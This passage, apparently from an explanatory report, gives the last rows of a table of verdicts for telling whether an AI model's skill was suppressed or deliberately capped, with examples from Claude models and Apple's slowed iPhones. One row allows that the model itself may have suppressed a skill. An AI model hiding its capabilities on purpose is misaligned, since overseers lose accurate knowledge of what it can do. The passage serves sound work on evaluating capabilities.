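| Suppressed skill shown | The model displays the missing skill after a change that couldn't have taught it, and comparable models gain much less from the same change | Whether the developer, the model or an accident suppressed it |
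| Deliberate cap shown | An admission, an internal document or well-supported testimony that ties the developer's decision to this version | How much the cap lowers performance, unless someone has measured it |

A tester with only a paid account can sometimes show suppression, as happened with Claude 3 Sonnet's drawing of a cat. More often, reaching this third verdict requires access to the model's weights. With the slow iPhones, a new battery restored their speed, which justified the third verdict, and Apple's statement then justified the fourth.

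A case can also reach the fourth verdict without first reaching the others. Anthropic's admission was enough to show a deliberate cap on Claude Fable 5's AI research answers, even though no outsider had found a gap in its scores. Anthropic also admitted trying to reduce the skill that CyberGym tests in Claude Opus 4.7, but the model's flat CyberGym result doesn't reach even the first verdict because ordinary variation could explain it.
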